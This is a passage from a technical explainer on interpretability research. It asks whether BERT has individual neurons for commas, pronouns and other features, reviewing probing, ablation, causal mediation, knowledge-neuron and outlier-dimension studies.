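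However, the Gaussian probe can use patterns that a linear probe misses. Suppose a dimension is about 4 on subject pronouns, −4 on object pronouns and close to 0 on everything else, and the two kinds of pronoun are equally common. The dimension averages about 0 on both pronouns and other words, so a linear probe cannot separate them using this dimension alone. The Gaussian probe also uses the variance, which is about 16 for pronouns. If the variance for other words is 1, the probe treats a value of 4 as about 450 times as likely for a pronoun as for another word.

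*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) compared the linear and Gaussian probes with two newer ones on 29 language-attribute pairs in BERT. The Gaussian probe was more accurate except when it used many dimensions.

### Good probes with bad rankings

The Gaussian probe may reach that accuracy by choosing better dimensions, or just by making better use of whatever dimensions it receives. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated these explanations by giving one probe the other's ranking. They also tested each ranking in reverse, with the supposedly worst dimensions first, and a random order.

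They added a third ranking, Probeless, that needs no classifier. It calculates a dimension's average value for each label, then sums the absolute differences between every pair of averages. A dimension that averages 2 on pronouns, 0.5 on nouns and 0 on verbs scores 1.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 4. The calculation is fast, but it ignores how much the values vary around each average. A dimension whose averages differ by 2 outranks one whose averages differ by 1, even if the first dimension's values vary so much that they barely separate the labels.

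The main tests covered 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, drawn from nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers. In almost half of them, the results were as one would hope: whichever probe was used, every ranking did better than the random order, which did better than every reversed ranking.

In the remaining cases, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of dimensions. In one group, once the probes had enough dimensions, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the linear probe with its own best ranking. In the others the reverse was true, because the Gaussian probe failed to model the data and sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label. A researcher who tested each ranking only with the probe that produced it would have drawn the wrong conclusion in many of these cases.

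In most of the part-of-speech tests, the Gaussian probe won with bad rankings. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorisation. Part-of-speech data contain many closed-class words, such as pronouns and determiners, and a probe that memorises a few dozen of them labels a large share of the tokens correctly. The Gaussian probe was also less selective than the linear one in every combination, once both had enough dimensions. High accuracy on pronouns is therefore particularly poor evidence that a researcher has found the dimensions that represent them.

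The rankings were still useful, since each probe generally did better with a ranking than with its reverse. With small sets of dimensions, even the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, which became better only as the sets grew. The Gaussian ranking may therefore be the better starting point for finding a handful of dimensions, even though the Gaussian probe's accuracy scores are less trustworthy. Antverg and Belinkov also stress that BERT may not use the dimensions that best predict an attribute, and no probe can detect whether it does.

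### Comparing the rankings by vote

If accuracy depends so much on the probe, researchers need another way to judge a ranking. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that even randomly chosen dimensions can give high accuracy. For each part of speech, they trained a linear classifier to separate its words from an equal number of others, so guessing would give 50%. The classifier was 81% accurate with 30 randomly chosen dimensions of a BERT layer and 92% accurate with 100. The best ranking method reached 95% and 98% with the same numbers of dimensions. Identifying pronouns with 95% accuracy from 100 selected dimensions would therefore be less impressive than it sounds.

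No one knows the true set of dimensions for any tag, so Fan and colleagues measured how much six methods agree. They compared each method's top 10, 30 and 50 hidden-state dimensions in layers 1, 6 and 12. The overlap between two lists is the number of dimensions in both, divided by the number in at least one.

| Method | What it ranks dimensions by | Average overlap with the other methods |
|---|---|---|
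| Probeless | Difference between average values | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | Weights of a linear probe, both penalties | 0.258 |
| Lasso | Weights of a linear probe, λ₁ penalty only | 0.240 |
| Ridge | Weights of a linear probe, λ₂ penalty only | 0.177 |
| Intersection over union | Match between high values and the tag | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | Greedy gain in prediction | 0.086 |
| Random order | Chance | 0.021 |

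For two lists of 30 dimensions, an overlap of 0.269 means that they share about 13, and 0.086 means about five. Two random lists would share about one. Some pairs of rankings agreed much more closely, with Probeless and the elastic net sharing up to 66% of their top dimensions. Probeless also came first on a second score, which gives more weight to dimensions near the top of the lists. Its lead was clearest in BERT's last layer, where the elastic net and lasso rankings agreed less with the others.

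The agreement is well above chance, so the top dimensions are not just a product of one method. But Fan and colleagues go too far in calling Probeless the most reliable method, because methods can agree and still be wrong. The vote is also uneven, since three of the six methods are versions of the same linear probe. The researchers acknowledge that similar methods could skew the result and hope to reduce the problem by including more varied ones.

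Fan and colleagues connect the Gaussian ranking's low score with the memorisation that Antverg and Belinkov found. The method's greedy selection could also explain it. A greedy method skips dimensions that duplicate its earlier choices, while the other methods can list several near-copies together, so even a perfect greedy ranking could overlap little with theirs.

Intersection over union comes closest to testing for a comma neuron. It sets a threshold for each dimension and ranks the dimensions by the overlap score from the earlier list-comma example. A dimension that fired on every comma and nothing else would score 1, while one that only helped a probe rule out other tags would score close to 0. The score measures how well a dimension identifies commas on its own, whereas a linear probe's weights reflect what the dimension contributes alongside the others. Fan and colleagues used the method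 only to rank hidden-state dimensions and averaged their comparison over all the tags, but the same calculation would work for the 36,864 feed-forward neurons.

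## Whether BERT uses the neurons

A probe can show that a neuron carries information about commas, but not that BERT's predictions depend on that neuron. To test whether they do, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model processes a text and check whether the output changes.

When researchers overwrite a neuron's activation, the result can depend on the new value they choose. Suppose a hidden-state dimension averages 6 on commas and 5 on other tokens. Setting it to 5 on every token removes the difference. Setting it to 0 does too, but it also gives later layers a value they rarely receive, so the predictions could get worse for reasons unrelated to commas. Zero is a more natural choice for a feed-forward neuron, because GELU outputs values close to zero when the neuron is inactive.

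### Removing neurons from translation models

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, ran tests of this kind on recurrent networks. They trained 15 networks to translate from English into five languages and three more to reproduce the English. They assumed that separately trained networks learn the same important properties, so they ranked neurons by how closely each one matched its most similar neuron in any other network, with the closest matches ranked highest. They did this for the top layer of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence.

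They then set groups of neurons to zero and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. In a network that translated into Spanish, removing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. Dalvi and colleagues used the same ranking in networks with about 2,000 neurons, where removing the top 50 also lowered the score by 15 to 20 points and removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point.

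Many of the top neurons in both studies tracked a word's position in the sentence. In one network, Bau and colleagues found that position explained 92% of the variance of the top-ranked neuron and 88% of the second, while the identity of the current word explained 94% of the variance of the third. Dalvi and colleagues reported that some of the other top neurons responded to conjunctions, determiners and punctuation.

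The group of neurons whose removal harmed translation most included neurons for punctuation. But the researchers removed the neurons together, so the BLEU scores don't show how much of the loss came from punctuation. A network that can no longer track word order may translate badly even if its punctuation neurons are intact.

Dalvi and colleagues also removed neurons in the order their probes had ranked them for predicting parts of speech. Removing the top-ranked neurons hurt translation more than removing the bottom-ranked ones, but less than removing the neurons that recurred across networks. The neurons that best predicted parts of speech were therefore not the most important ones for translation.

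One kind of punctuation neuron tended to recur. Bau and colleagues searched each translation network for the neuron that best detected whether a word was inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. They scored the neurons by F1, which is high only if a neuron detects most of these words and rarely flags others. In 13 of the 15 networks, the best neuron scored between 0.54 and 0.76, while the second best never scored above 0.44. All 13 were among the top 37 neurons of their networks, so removing the top 50 would remove them. Like the quotation cell that Karpathy and colleagues found, these neurons indicate whether the current text is inside a pair of marks and need not respond to the marks themselves.

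Bau and colleagues changed the activation of one tense neuron at a verb, using its average values for the two tenses. The translation changed from past to present in 67% of cases and from present to past in 49%. Changing the five best neurons for number succeeded in at most 37% of cases, and changing the five best for gender succeeded in 21%. The researchers suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons. The tense result is stronger evidence of a neuron's role than a fall in BLEU, because the translation changed as expected from the neuron's label.

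### Information in BERT that the model does not use

Antverg and Belinkov applied this approach to the hidden-state dimensions of multilingual BERT. The second pitfall they describe, after mistaking a good probe for a good ranking, is assuming that BERT uses the dimensions that best predict an attribute. They tested this assumption for tense, number and gender in English, Spanish and French, using the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings.

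Surprisingly, the researchers could usually set about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without causing more errors in BERT's output. When they removed 600 to 700, BERT made many errors, mostly by predicting nonsensical punctuation. An ablation may therefore make a model produce more commas even if the removed neurons had nothing to do with commas.

Their second intervention moved the dimensions towards a different value of the attribute. To turn a masculine word into a feminine one, they replaced each selected dimension h of its vector with

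h + α(q_f − q_m)

where q_f and q_m are the dimension's averages on feminine and masculine words. The multiplier α is 8 for the top-ranked dimension and falls towards 0 for the lowest-ranked. If a top-ranked dimension averages 0.2 on masculine words and 0.5 on feminine ones, the intervention adds 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 to it.

The researchers counted how often BERT predicted the right dictionary word in the wrong form, such as "made" for "makes". They call this measure "correct lemma, wrong value". Counting all errors would not show whether the intervention had affected only the intended attribute, because an error such as "prepared" for "makes" changes the verb as well as the tense. For each ranking, they changed more and more dimensions until the measure stopped rising. The table shows the results for the last layer, with the number of dimensions changed in brackets.

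| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking, which had been the best for probing with few dimensions, came last in every row. Probeless had usually done worse than the others in the probing tests, but here it mostly had the largest effect and needed fewer dimensions. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless selects more of the dimensions that BERT uses.

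However, the intervention favours Probeless. It moves each dimension in proportion to the difference between its averages for masculine and feminine words, and Probeless ranks dimensions by that same difference. Its top 50 dimensions are therefore the ones that can move furthest. The probe-based rankings can include dimensions that hardly move because their averages are close together, even though they separate masculine from feminine words reliably. Comparing the rankings with shifts of equal total size would show how much of Probeless's lead remains.

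Probeless was also less specific. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 dimensions it ranked highest changed 49% of the words, but only 37% were the right word in the wrong form. Setting the same dimensions to zero changed 1% of words, none of them in the intended way.

A multiplier of 8 also pushes the top dimensions well past their normal averages. The experiment shows that BERT's output can respond to these dimensions, but not how much it depends on the smaller differences in their values between ordinary words.

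The results were similar in a BERT trained only on English. In its last layer, modifying 30 dimensions from the Probeless ranking changed the tense in 55% of cases, and modifying 40 from the linear ranking changed it in 59%. The best result for number was only 22%. Commas have neither tense nor number, so they would need a different test.

### Choosing between "he" and "she"

Researchers can also give a neuron the value it would take in a slightly different sentence. This avoids artificial values like those above. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to find the neurons through which a profession affects GPT-2's choice of pronoun.

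After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional increase in the ratio:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, the researchers keep "nurse" in the text but give the neuron the value it takes for "man". If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. To measure the direct effect, they change the word to "man" and hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".

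The dataset combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 112, compared with 0.12 in an untrained copy, so nearly all of the effect came from training. Changing a tiny fraction of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. Most of these neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

The method partly explains the concentration in early layers. Replacing every embedding coordinate of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as replacing the word, so changing the embeddings alone can produce the whole effect. The researchers changed neurons only at "nurse", but by the later layers attention has already copied information about the nurse to "said" and "that".

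The neurons Vig and colleagues studied are hidden-state dimensions measured at a noun, so they do not necessarily fire on pronouns as the neurons in Ecco's pronoun groups do. When the researchers replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect in GPT-2 medium was spread much more evenly over the layers, so they did not find one place in the network that controls all pronouns. They also tested BERT and two other masked models, and report that their main findings apply to these models to a lesser extent.

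Mueller, Xia and Linzen (*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, 2022) applied mediation analysis to grammatical agreement, as in "the author writes" and "the authors write", in several models, including multilingual BERT. They found two patterns in how agreement neurons are distributed over the layers, and both appeared regardless of the language or type of model. Different languages shared agreement neurons in models that predict text from left to right, but the researchers do not extend this conclusion to masked models such as BERT.

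They also warn that a masked model's choices obscure how sensitive its neurons are to agreement. For example, if an ablation lowers BERT's probability for "writes" from 60% to 40% and raises its probability for "write" from 5% to 15%, a test that counts only right and wrong choices would miss this large effect because "writes" is still the more probable word.

A neuron that affects agreement may have a broader role than a single experiment suggests. A 2025 paper on large language models states its finding in its title, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. If the same is true of BERT, a neuron that affects pronoun choice could also affect verbs or determiners, so researchers would have to test those too before calling it a pronoun neuron.

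### Knowledge neurons

The best-known causal experiments on BERT's feed-forward neurons concern facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT-base sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]". They then searched all 12 layers, at the masked position, for neurons that help the model predict "Dublin".

For each neuron, let P(a) be the probability of the right answer when the researchers fix the neuron's activation at a, and let A be its normal activation. The neuron's score is

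A ∫₀¹ P′(tA) dt

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. The researchers approximate the integral by raising the activation from zero to A in 20 steps and adding up the changes. This method is called integrated gradients. Using only the rate of change at A could miss an important neuron. Suppose the probability rises from 10% to 30% as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level up to the normal value of 2. The rate at 2 is zero, but the integral includes the earlier rise and gives a score of 0.20.

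For a single neuron, the integral equals P(A) − P(0), so the score, as Dai and colleagues define it, is how much BERT's probability would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero.

Completing the sentence also requires neurons for grammar and word choice, which the researchers wanted to exclude. They wrote each fact in an average of about nine ways and kept only neurons that scored highly in most versions, adjusting the threshold until each relation had an average of two to five neurons per fact. The procedure is therefore designed to discard neurons for features like commas and pronouns. To find those neurons with it, researchers would have to make the comma or pronoun the masked answer.

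For comparison, the team selected neurons by their activation instead of their score:

| Measure | Knowledge neurons | Neurons selected by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Average number shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the right answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

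The changes in probability are relative, so a fall of 29% would take a probability of 40% to about 28%. The last column shows that selecting neurons by their activity, as Ecco's and other studies do, can be misleading. Some of the most active neurons are active for almost any fact, and removing them hardly affects the answer.

The researchers selected knowledge neurons because setting them to zero lowered the right answer's probability, so it is no surprise that suppressing them does the same. They also ran a more independent test on new sentences collected from the web, masking the answer in those that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 in these sentences, 0.019 in sentences that mentioned only the first part, and slightly negative in random ones.

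The researchers also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' value vectors, which are columns of W2. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from each column and added eight times the new answer's. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer came first in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the new one. This shows that the neurons are a good place to insert an answer, but not that BERT had stored the old answer there, since any neuron that is active on the right prompts could carry the new word vector into the output.

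### Neurons for "this" and "these"

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. Their experiment comes closest to a causal test of feed-forward neurons for closed-class words in BERT. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", the determiner has to agree with the noun. They treated the determiner as the answer and searched for neurons that raise its probability.

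The researchers made 1,000 sentences with different contexts for each of 283 determiner-noun combinations. Neuron 2096 in layer 10 (counting from 0) passed the search for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neuron 1094 in layer 9 passed for every combination with "these" or "those". Neither neuron passed for determiners of the other grammatical number.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely before a noun, although the search had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those". It also made most singular words more likely. The likelihood of words that fit both singular and plural nouns changed little. Setting the singular neuron to zero had the opposite but weaker effect.

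The neurons don't follow the grammatical rule exactly. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is more common before plural nouns but is also grammatical in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and that the patterns only resemble grammatical categories. "Plural determiner neuron" is therefore an approximate label, even though the neuron affects the output.

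Editing the neurons rarely changed which determiner BERT gave the higher probability. Before the edit, this was the grammatical determiner in every sentence pair in this test. Afterwards, it was still the grammatical one in 94.8% of pairs. In three other sets of sentences about determiners and nouns, the share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. The researchers argue that the rest of the model determines the final choice, and that feed-forward neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They note that editing facts in this way has also been unreliable in other models, with success rates from 1.66% to 47.86%.

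The effect on probabilities could be large even though few choices changed, as in the example of "writes" and "write". A neuron can contribute to a prediction without being necessary for the right choice.

Dai and colleagues claimed less than the name "knowledge neurons" suggests. They described their manipulations as a proof of concept, left precise control to future work, and expected that editing more neurons would change more facts. Niu and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against the idea that a few neurons store a fact or a rule. It does not contradict the measured changes in probability, and their experiment adds evidence that single feed-forward neurons can affect closed-class words.

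Both teams selected neurons by their effect on BERT's prediction of a masked word. The plural neuron's value makes "these" more likely, but the search doesn't show what its key detects. The neuron might respond to the plural noun nearby and stay inactive when "these" is visible in the text. If researchers masked the comma in "When he left, she stayed" and ran the same search, they would find neurons that help BERT predict a comma. They would have to measure those neurons' activations on unmasked text to learn whether they also fire on commas.

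### Removing the comma itself

A simpler experiment is to delete the commas from a text and see whether the model's predictions get worse. This tests whether the model uses the commas, but it cannot identify a comma neuron. Deleting a comma changes every activation at its position, moves later tokens one place to the left, and removes a vector that other tokens could attend to. Any of these changes could make the predictions worse.

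Other interventions narrow down the cause:

| Intervention | What changes directly | What worse predictions would show |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the comma | The token and the positions after it | The model uses the comma or the original spacing |
| Replace it with another token | The token only | The model uses the comma, or the replacement misleads it |
| Replace its hidden state in one layer | All 768 coordinates at that position | Later layers use something in the comma's vector |
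| Change one feed-forward neuron at the comma | One of 3,072 activations in that layer | Later computation uses that neuron |

Only the last intervention tests a neuron. The same distinction separates the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" from the indirect effect through one neuron. Suppose replacing a comma lowers the probability BERT gives the correct word nearby from 60% to 40%. If researchers instead keep the comma and set a supposed comma neuron to the value it takes after the replacement, the probability might fall only to 59.8%. This would show that the prediction depends heavily on the comma but very little on that neuron.

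A large effect from changing the neuron would not show that it is specific to commas. A neuron that fires on commas, conjunctions and the starts of sentences could affect predictions at all of them. Researchers would therefore also have to change its activation at tokens other than commas. Setting a true comma neuron to zero there should make almost no difference, because its activation would already be close to zero.

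## Redundant neurons and outlier dimensions

Setting a true comma neuron to zero may barely change BERT's predictions if other neurons carry the same signal. Some researchers have measured how common this duplication is, but others found that BERT depends heavily on a few hidden-state dimensions with extreme values. Those values are related to how common a token is, so some supposed comma or pronoun neurons may track frequency instead.

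### Measuring duplication

To compare two neurons, researchers record both activations at every token of a text. If aₜ and bₜ are the activations at token t, and ā and b̄ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

The correlation between two neurons' activations is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises, and close to 0 if they have no linear relation.

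In their 2020 study of redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues calculated the correlation r between every pair of BERT-base's 9,984 hidden-state dimensions, not its feed-forward neurons. They defined the distance between two dimensions as 1 − |r|, so perfectly negatively correlated dimensions also count as duplicates. A clustering algorithm then started with each dimension in its own cluster and kept merging the closest clusters until the distance between them passed a threshold.

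The researchers kept one randomly chosen dimension from each cluster and trained classifiers on these alone. At a threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85% of the dimensions on average, and average accuracy over 11 tasks was 88.2%, compared with 88.3% for the full set. For part-of-speech tagging, they could discard even more:

| Threshold | Correlation needed to merge | Dimensions kept | Tagging accuracy |
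|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9,984 | 95.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2,556 | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,215 | 96.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 792 | 96.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 443 | 95.6% |

Dalvi and colleagues call two neurons redundant if they serve the same purpose when a classifier uses BERT's vectors as fixed inputs. They removed dimensions only from the classifier's input, and BERT still used all of them to compute the vectors, so the result doesn't show that BERT itself would work with 15% of its dimensions.

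A correlation of 0.3 means that one dimension accounts for only 9% of the other's variance, so the discarded dimensions are not near-copies of the ones kept. The classifiers may also need few dimensions, since Fan and colleagues got high accuracy even from randomly chosen ones. Keeping 792 dimensions at random would show how much the clustering matters.

Many of the 792 clusters may each be one coordinate followed through the layers. Their number is close to 768, the number of coordinates in one hidden state, and raising the threshold to 0.8 only lowers it to 764. Each layer also adds its results to the vector it receives, so a coordinate's value in one layer resembles its value in the next. If the clusters are mostly of this kind, a dimension could have many near-copies in other layers but few in its own. The 85% would then be weak evidence about feed-forward neurons, which each layer computes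 afresh with its own weights.

Another reason to expect redundancy among feed-forward neurons is that the 3,072 weighted sums in a layer all come from the same 768 numbers, so at most 768 of them can vary independently before the activation function. But no two neurons have to be strongly correlated for this to be true. Nikolaev and Padó found clusters of only mildly correlated dimensions in the feed-forward outputs they studied. The first principal component explained 5% of the variance in layer 6 and 25% in layer 11.

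Dalvi and colleagues used a different method for their second figure, that at least 92% of the dimensions can be removed for any one task. They ranked the dimensions with an elastic-net probe and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 97% of the full classifier's accuracy. Part-of-speech tagging needed 290 dimensions, and finding phrase boundaries needed 750, the most of any task. This figure measures more than duplication, because the removable dimensions include some that are merely irrelevant to the task.

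### What this means for a comma group

Suppose 20 feed-forward neurons fire on every comma and nothing else, each with an activation of 1, and each adds 0.1 to the token's vector in the same direction. Together they add 2. If a researcher sets one of them to zero, the others still add 1.9, and later layers may respond almost as before. That neuron would seem unimportant, even though it responds to every comma. The researcher would have to remove the whole group to see what the signal does.

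A researcher who found one of the 20 neurons would also not know where BERT represents commas, because the other 19 represent them equally well. NMF is useful here because it can group all 20 into one factor.

But high correlation can also hide a difference in what neurons detect. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has 500 commas and 20 semicolons. One neuron outputs 1 on commas and 0 elsewhere, and another outputs 1 on both marks and 0 elsewhere. Their correlation is 0.98, so a clustering algorithm would merge them almost immediately. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look at the semicolons alone or use a text with many more of them.

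### Similar models with different neurons

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, used correlations to compare models, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. Like Bau and colleagues, they matched each dimension with its closest counterpart, here in another layer or model, and averaged the correlations. The average was high between layers of the same model but low between models of different families.

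Models with different architectures had fairly similar representations on measures that compare whole layers, even though their individual dimensions behaved differently. The similarity was highest when the researchers predicted each dimension from a weighted sum of all the dimensions in the other model's layer.

One model might have a single comma dimension while another spreads the same signal over ten dimensions that also respond to other things. No dimension in the second model would closely match the comma dimension, but a weighted sum of the ten could reproduce it. A comma dimension in BERT is therefore weak evidence that other language models have one. The models that Wu and colleagues compared also had different training data, which they acknowledge as a possible cause of the differences. Their comparison doesn't show how much two copies of BERT would differ if only their random initialization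 were different.

### Two dimensions BERT cannot lose

At the end of each layer, BERT normalises the hidden state, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for coordinates whose scaling factor and bias are both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two of these outlier dimensions, 308 and 381 (counting from 0).

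The researchers disabled a dimension by setting its scaling factor and bias to zero in all 12 layers. They measured the effect on masked-word prediction, MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and STS-B (judging how similar two sentences are).

| Dimensions disabled | Masked-word loss | Change on MNLI | Change on STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | – | – |
| Two random ones | 2.32 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
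| 308 | 3.32 | −2.2 | −23.4 |
| 381 | 2.44 | −13.7 | −4.4 |
| 308 and 381 | 4.53 | −27.9 | −44.1 |

When the loss rises from 2.30 to 4.53, the typical probability BERT gives the right word falls from about 10% to about 1%. Disabling both dimensions changes only 48 parameters out of BERT's 110 million. BERT recovered most of the lost performance when the researchers disabled the dimensions before training it on a task instead of afterwards.

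The outlier dimensions are not specific to commas. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values in them for up to 95% of tokens, though they don't compare punctuation with other tokens. In one of their examples, RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, predicted a comma in place of the masked word "acclaim" after they disabled its two outlier dimensions. Like the nonsensical punctuation that Antverg and Belinkov saw when they removed hundreds of dimensions, this comma may be what a damaged model tends to output.

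### Position or frequency

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) traced the outliers to position. In their copy of BERT-base, dimension 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of hidden states. This number may differ from Kovaleva's because published copies of BERT-base have outliers in different dimensions. Both teams found the same outliers in RoBERTa, dimensions 77 and 588. Among BERT's input vectors, only the one for the first position had the same outlier as the hidden states. That position always holds the special token that opens a text, so the outlier is linked to this token, not to punctuation.

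The researchers also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and the outliers appeared only in the model with position vectors. But the model without position vectors predicted words very badly, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 354, compared with 4.3 for the other model. It may lack outliers because it never learned much, rather than specifically because it had no position vectors.

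Luo and colleagues found that setting the outliers to zero made little difference on three classification tasks. They removed the outliers only from the vectors they gave to a classifier, while Kovaleva and colleagues removed them inside BERT, where later layers depend on them, so the two results don't contradict each other.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) proposed a different cause, token frequency. They ran Wikipedia text through BERT and correlated the values of dimensions 308 and 381 with how often each token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation reached about 0.5, much higher than for random dimensions. It was strongest in the early layers for 308 and in the middle layers for 381. Leaving out the special tokens that open a text and separate its parts didn't change the overall pattern.

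The outliers also affect attention. BERT's attention heads often focus on separators and punctuation, but in the example Puccetti and colleagues show, this pattern vanished when they disabled the outliers. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with larger outlier values tended to receive more attention. Disabling dimension 381 also led BERT to predict more nouns and punctuation in place of masked words.

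To test whether frequency causes the outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models on altered text and measured accuracy on MNLI:

| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, half of frequent tokens replaced with rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

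The second model saw about a tenth as many separators and still developed a damaging outlier, so outliers can form without very frequent separators. The third model lost only 2.4 points. This supports the frequency explanation, but replacing words at random also makes the text less grammatical, and the researchers acknowledge that the outlier may matter less because the model is worse. Position and frequency may both play a part, since the two dimensions behave differently across the layers.

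### Frequency as an explanation for comma neurons

Commas and full stops are among the most frequent tokens in English, and common pronouns such as "he" and "it" are nearly as frequent. A neuron that tracked frequency would be active on all of them, so a researcher looking at a short passage could mistake it for a punctuation or pronoun neuron.

A feed-forward neuron could detect token frequency from an outlier dimension. Suppose the dimension has a value of 8 on very common tokens and 4 on rare ones, and the neuron gives it a weight of 0.5. The neuron's weighted sum is then 2 higher on common tokens. If that raises the sum from −1 to 1, the neuron's activation rises from −0.16 to 0.84.

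A comma detector can also be mistaken for a unit that tracks token frequency, because a correlation with frequency does not prove that a unit tracks it. Suppose commas and "the" each make up 5% of a text, and every other token has a frequency of 0.1%. A unit that is 1 on commas and 0 on everything else would have a correlation of 0.69 with token frequency, which is higher than any Puccetti and colleagues report for the outliers.

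If the README's caption is accurate, frequency alone probably doesn't explain Ecco's separate punctuation and pronoun groups. A group that responded only to frequency should fire on both punctuation and pronouns, and also on "the" and "of". But a group could still respond to both frequency and punctuation. The easiest check would be how the punctuation group responds to "the", which the caption doesn't include.

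### A control for frequency

A better test would compare frequent and rare tokens inside and outside each category:

| | Punctuation | Pronouns | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | comma, full stop | "he", "it" | "the", "of" |
| Rarer | semicolon, exclamation mark | "hers", "ours" | most nouns and verbs |

A frequency neuron should be active on the tokens in the top row, a punctuation neuron on those in the first column, and a pronoun neuron on those in the second. A neuron that responds only to commas should be active on just one of these tokens.

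Researchers could also estimate the effect of frequency from other words. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 1 on words that make up 0.01% of a text, 2 on words that make up 0.1%, and 3 on words that make up 1%. The average rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in frequency, so if commas make up 5% of the text, we would expect an average of about 3.7 on them. Frequency could explain an average of 3.8, but not 9. Few words are as common as the comma, so this estimate assumes that the trend continues above 1%. The neuron's activation on "the" would help to check that.

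Researchers could get stronger evidence by retraining the model on text in which each comma is replaced with one of ten new symbols chosen at random, instead of replacing frequent words at random. This would keep the grammar intact while making each symbol a tenth as common as the comma was. A neuron that tracked commas should respond fully to all ten symbols, but one that tracked frequency should respond less to each. In the example above, the frequency-tracking neuron's expected activation would fall from 3.7 to 2.7.

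### Very large activations in newer models

Work on left-to-right models suggests that frequency may not fully explain why some punctuation tokens behave unusually. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) examines activations far larger than the rest, which occur almost only on first tokens and on delimiters such as full stops and newlines. A feed-forward sublayer produces them when a token's vector lines up with a particular "trigger" direction.

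The first token reliably reaches this direction because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention sublayer changes it in the same way in every text. Full stops and newlines behave similarly for a different reason. Their input vectors point in nearly the same direction as the model's learned scaling factors, so they come out of normalisation unusually large, and several attention heads then process them much like a first token. Training may have given them that direction because they are frequent, but frequency would then be at most an indirect cause. The explanation for first tokens doesn't apply to BERT, whose first token can attend to the whole text.

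The effect varies between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) tested three Gemma models on the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold". Very large activations appeared only when the text began with a special token, so the full stop between the sentences was not enough to cause them.

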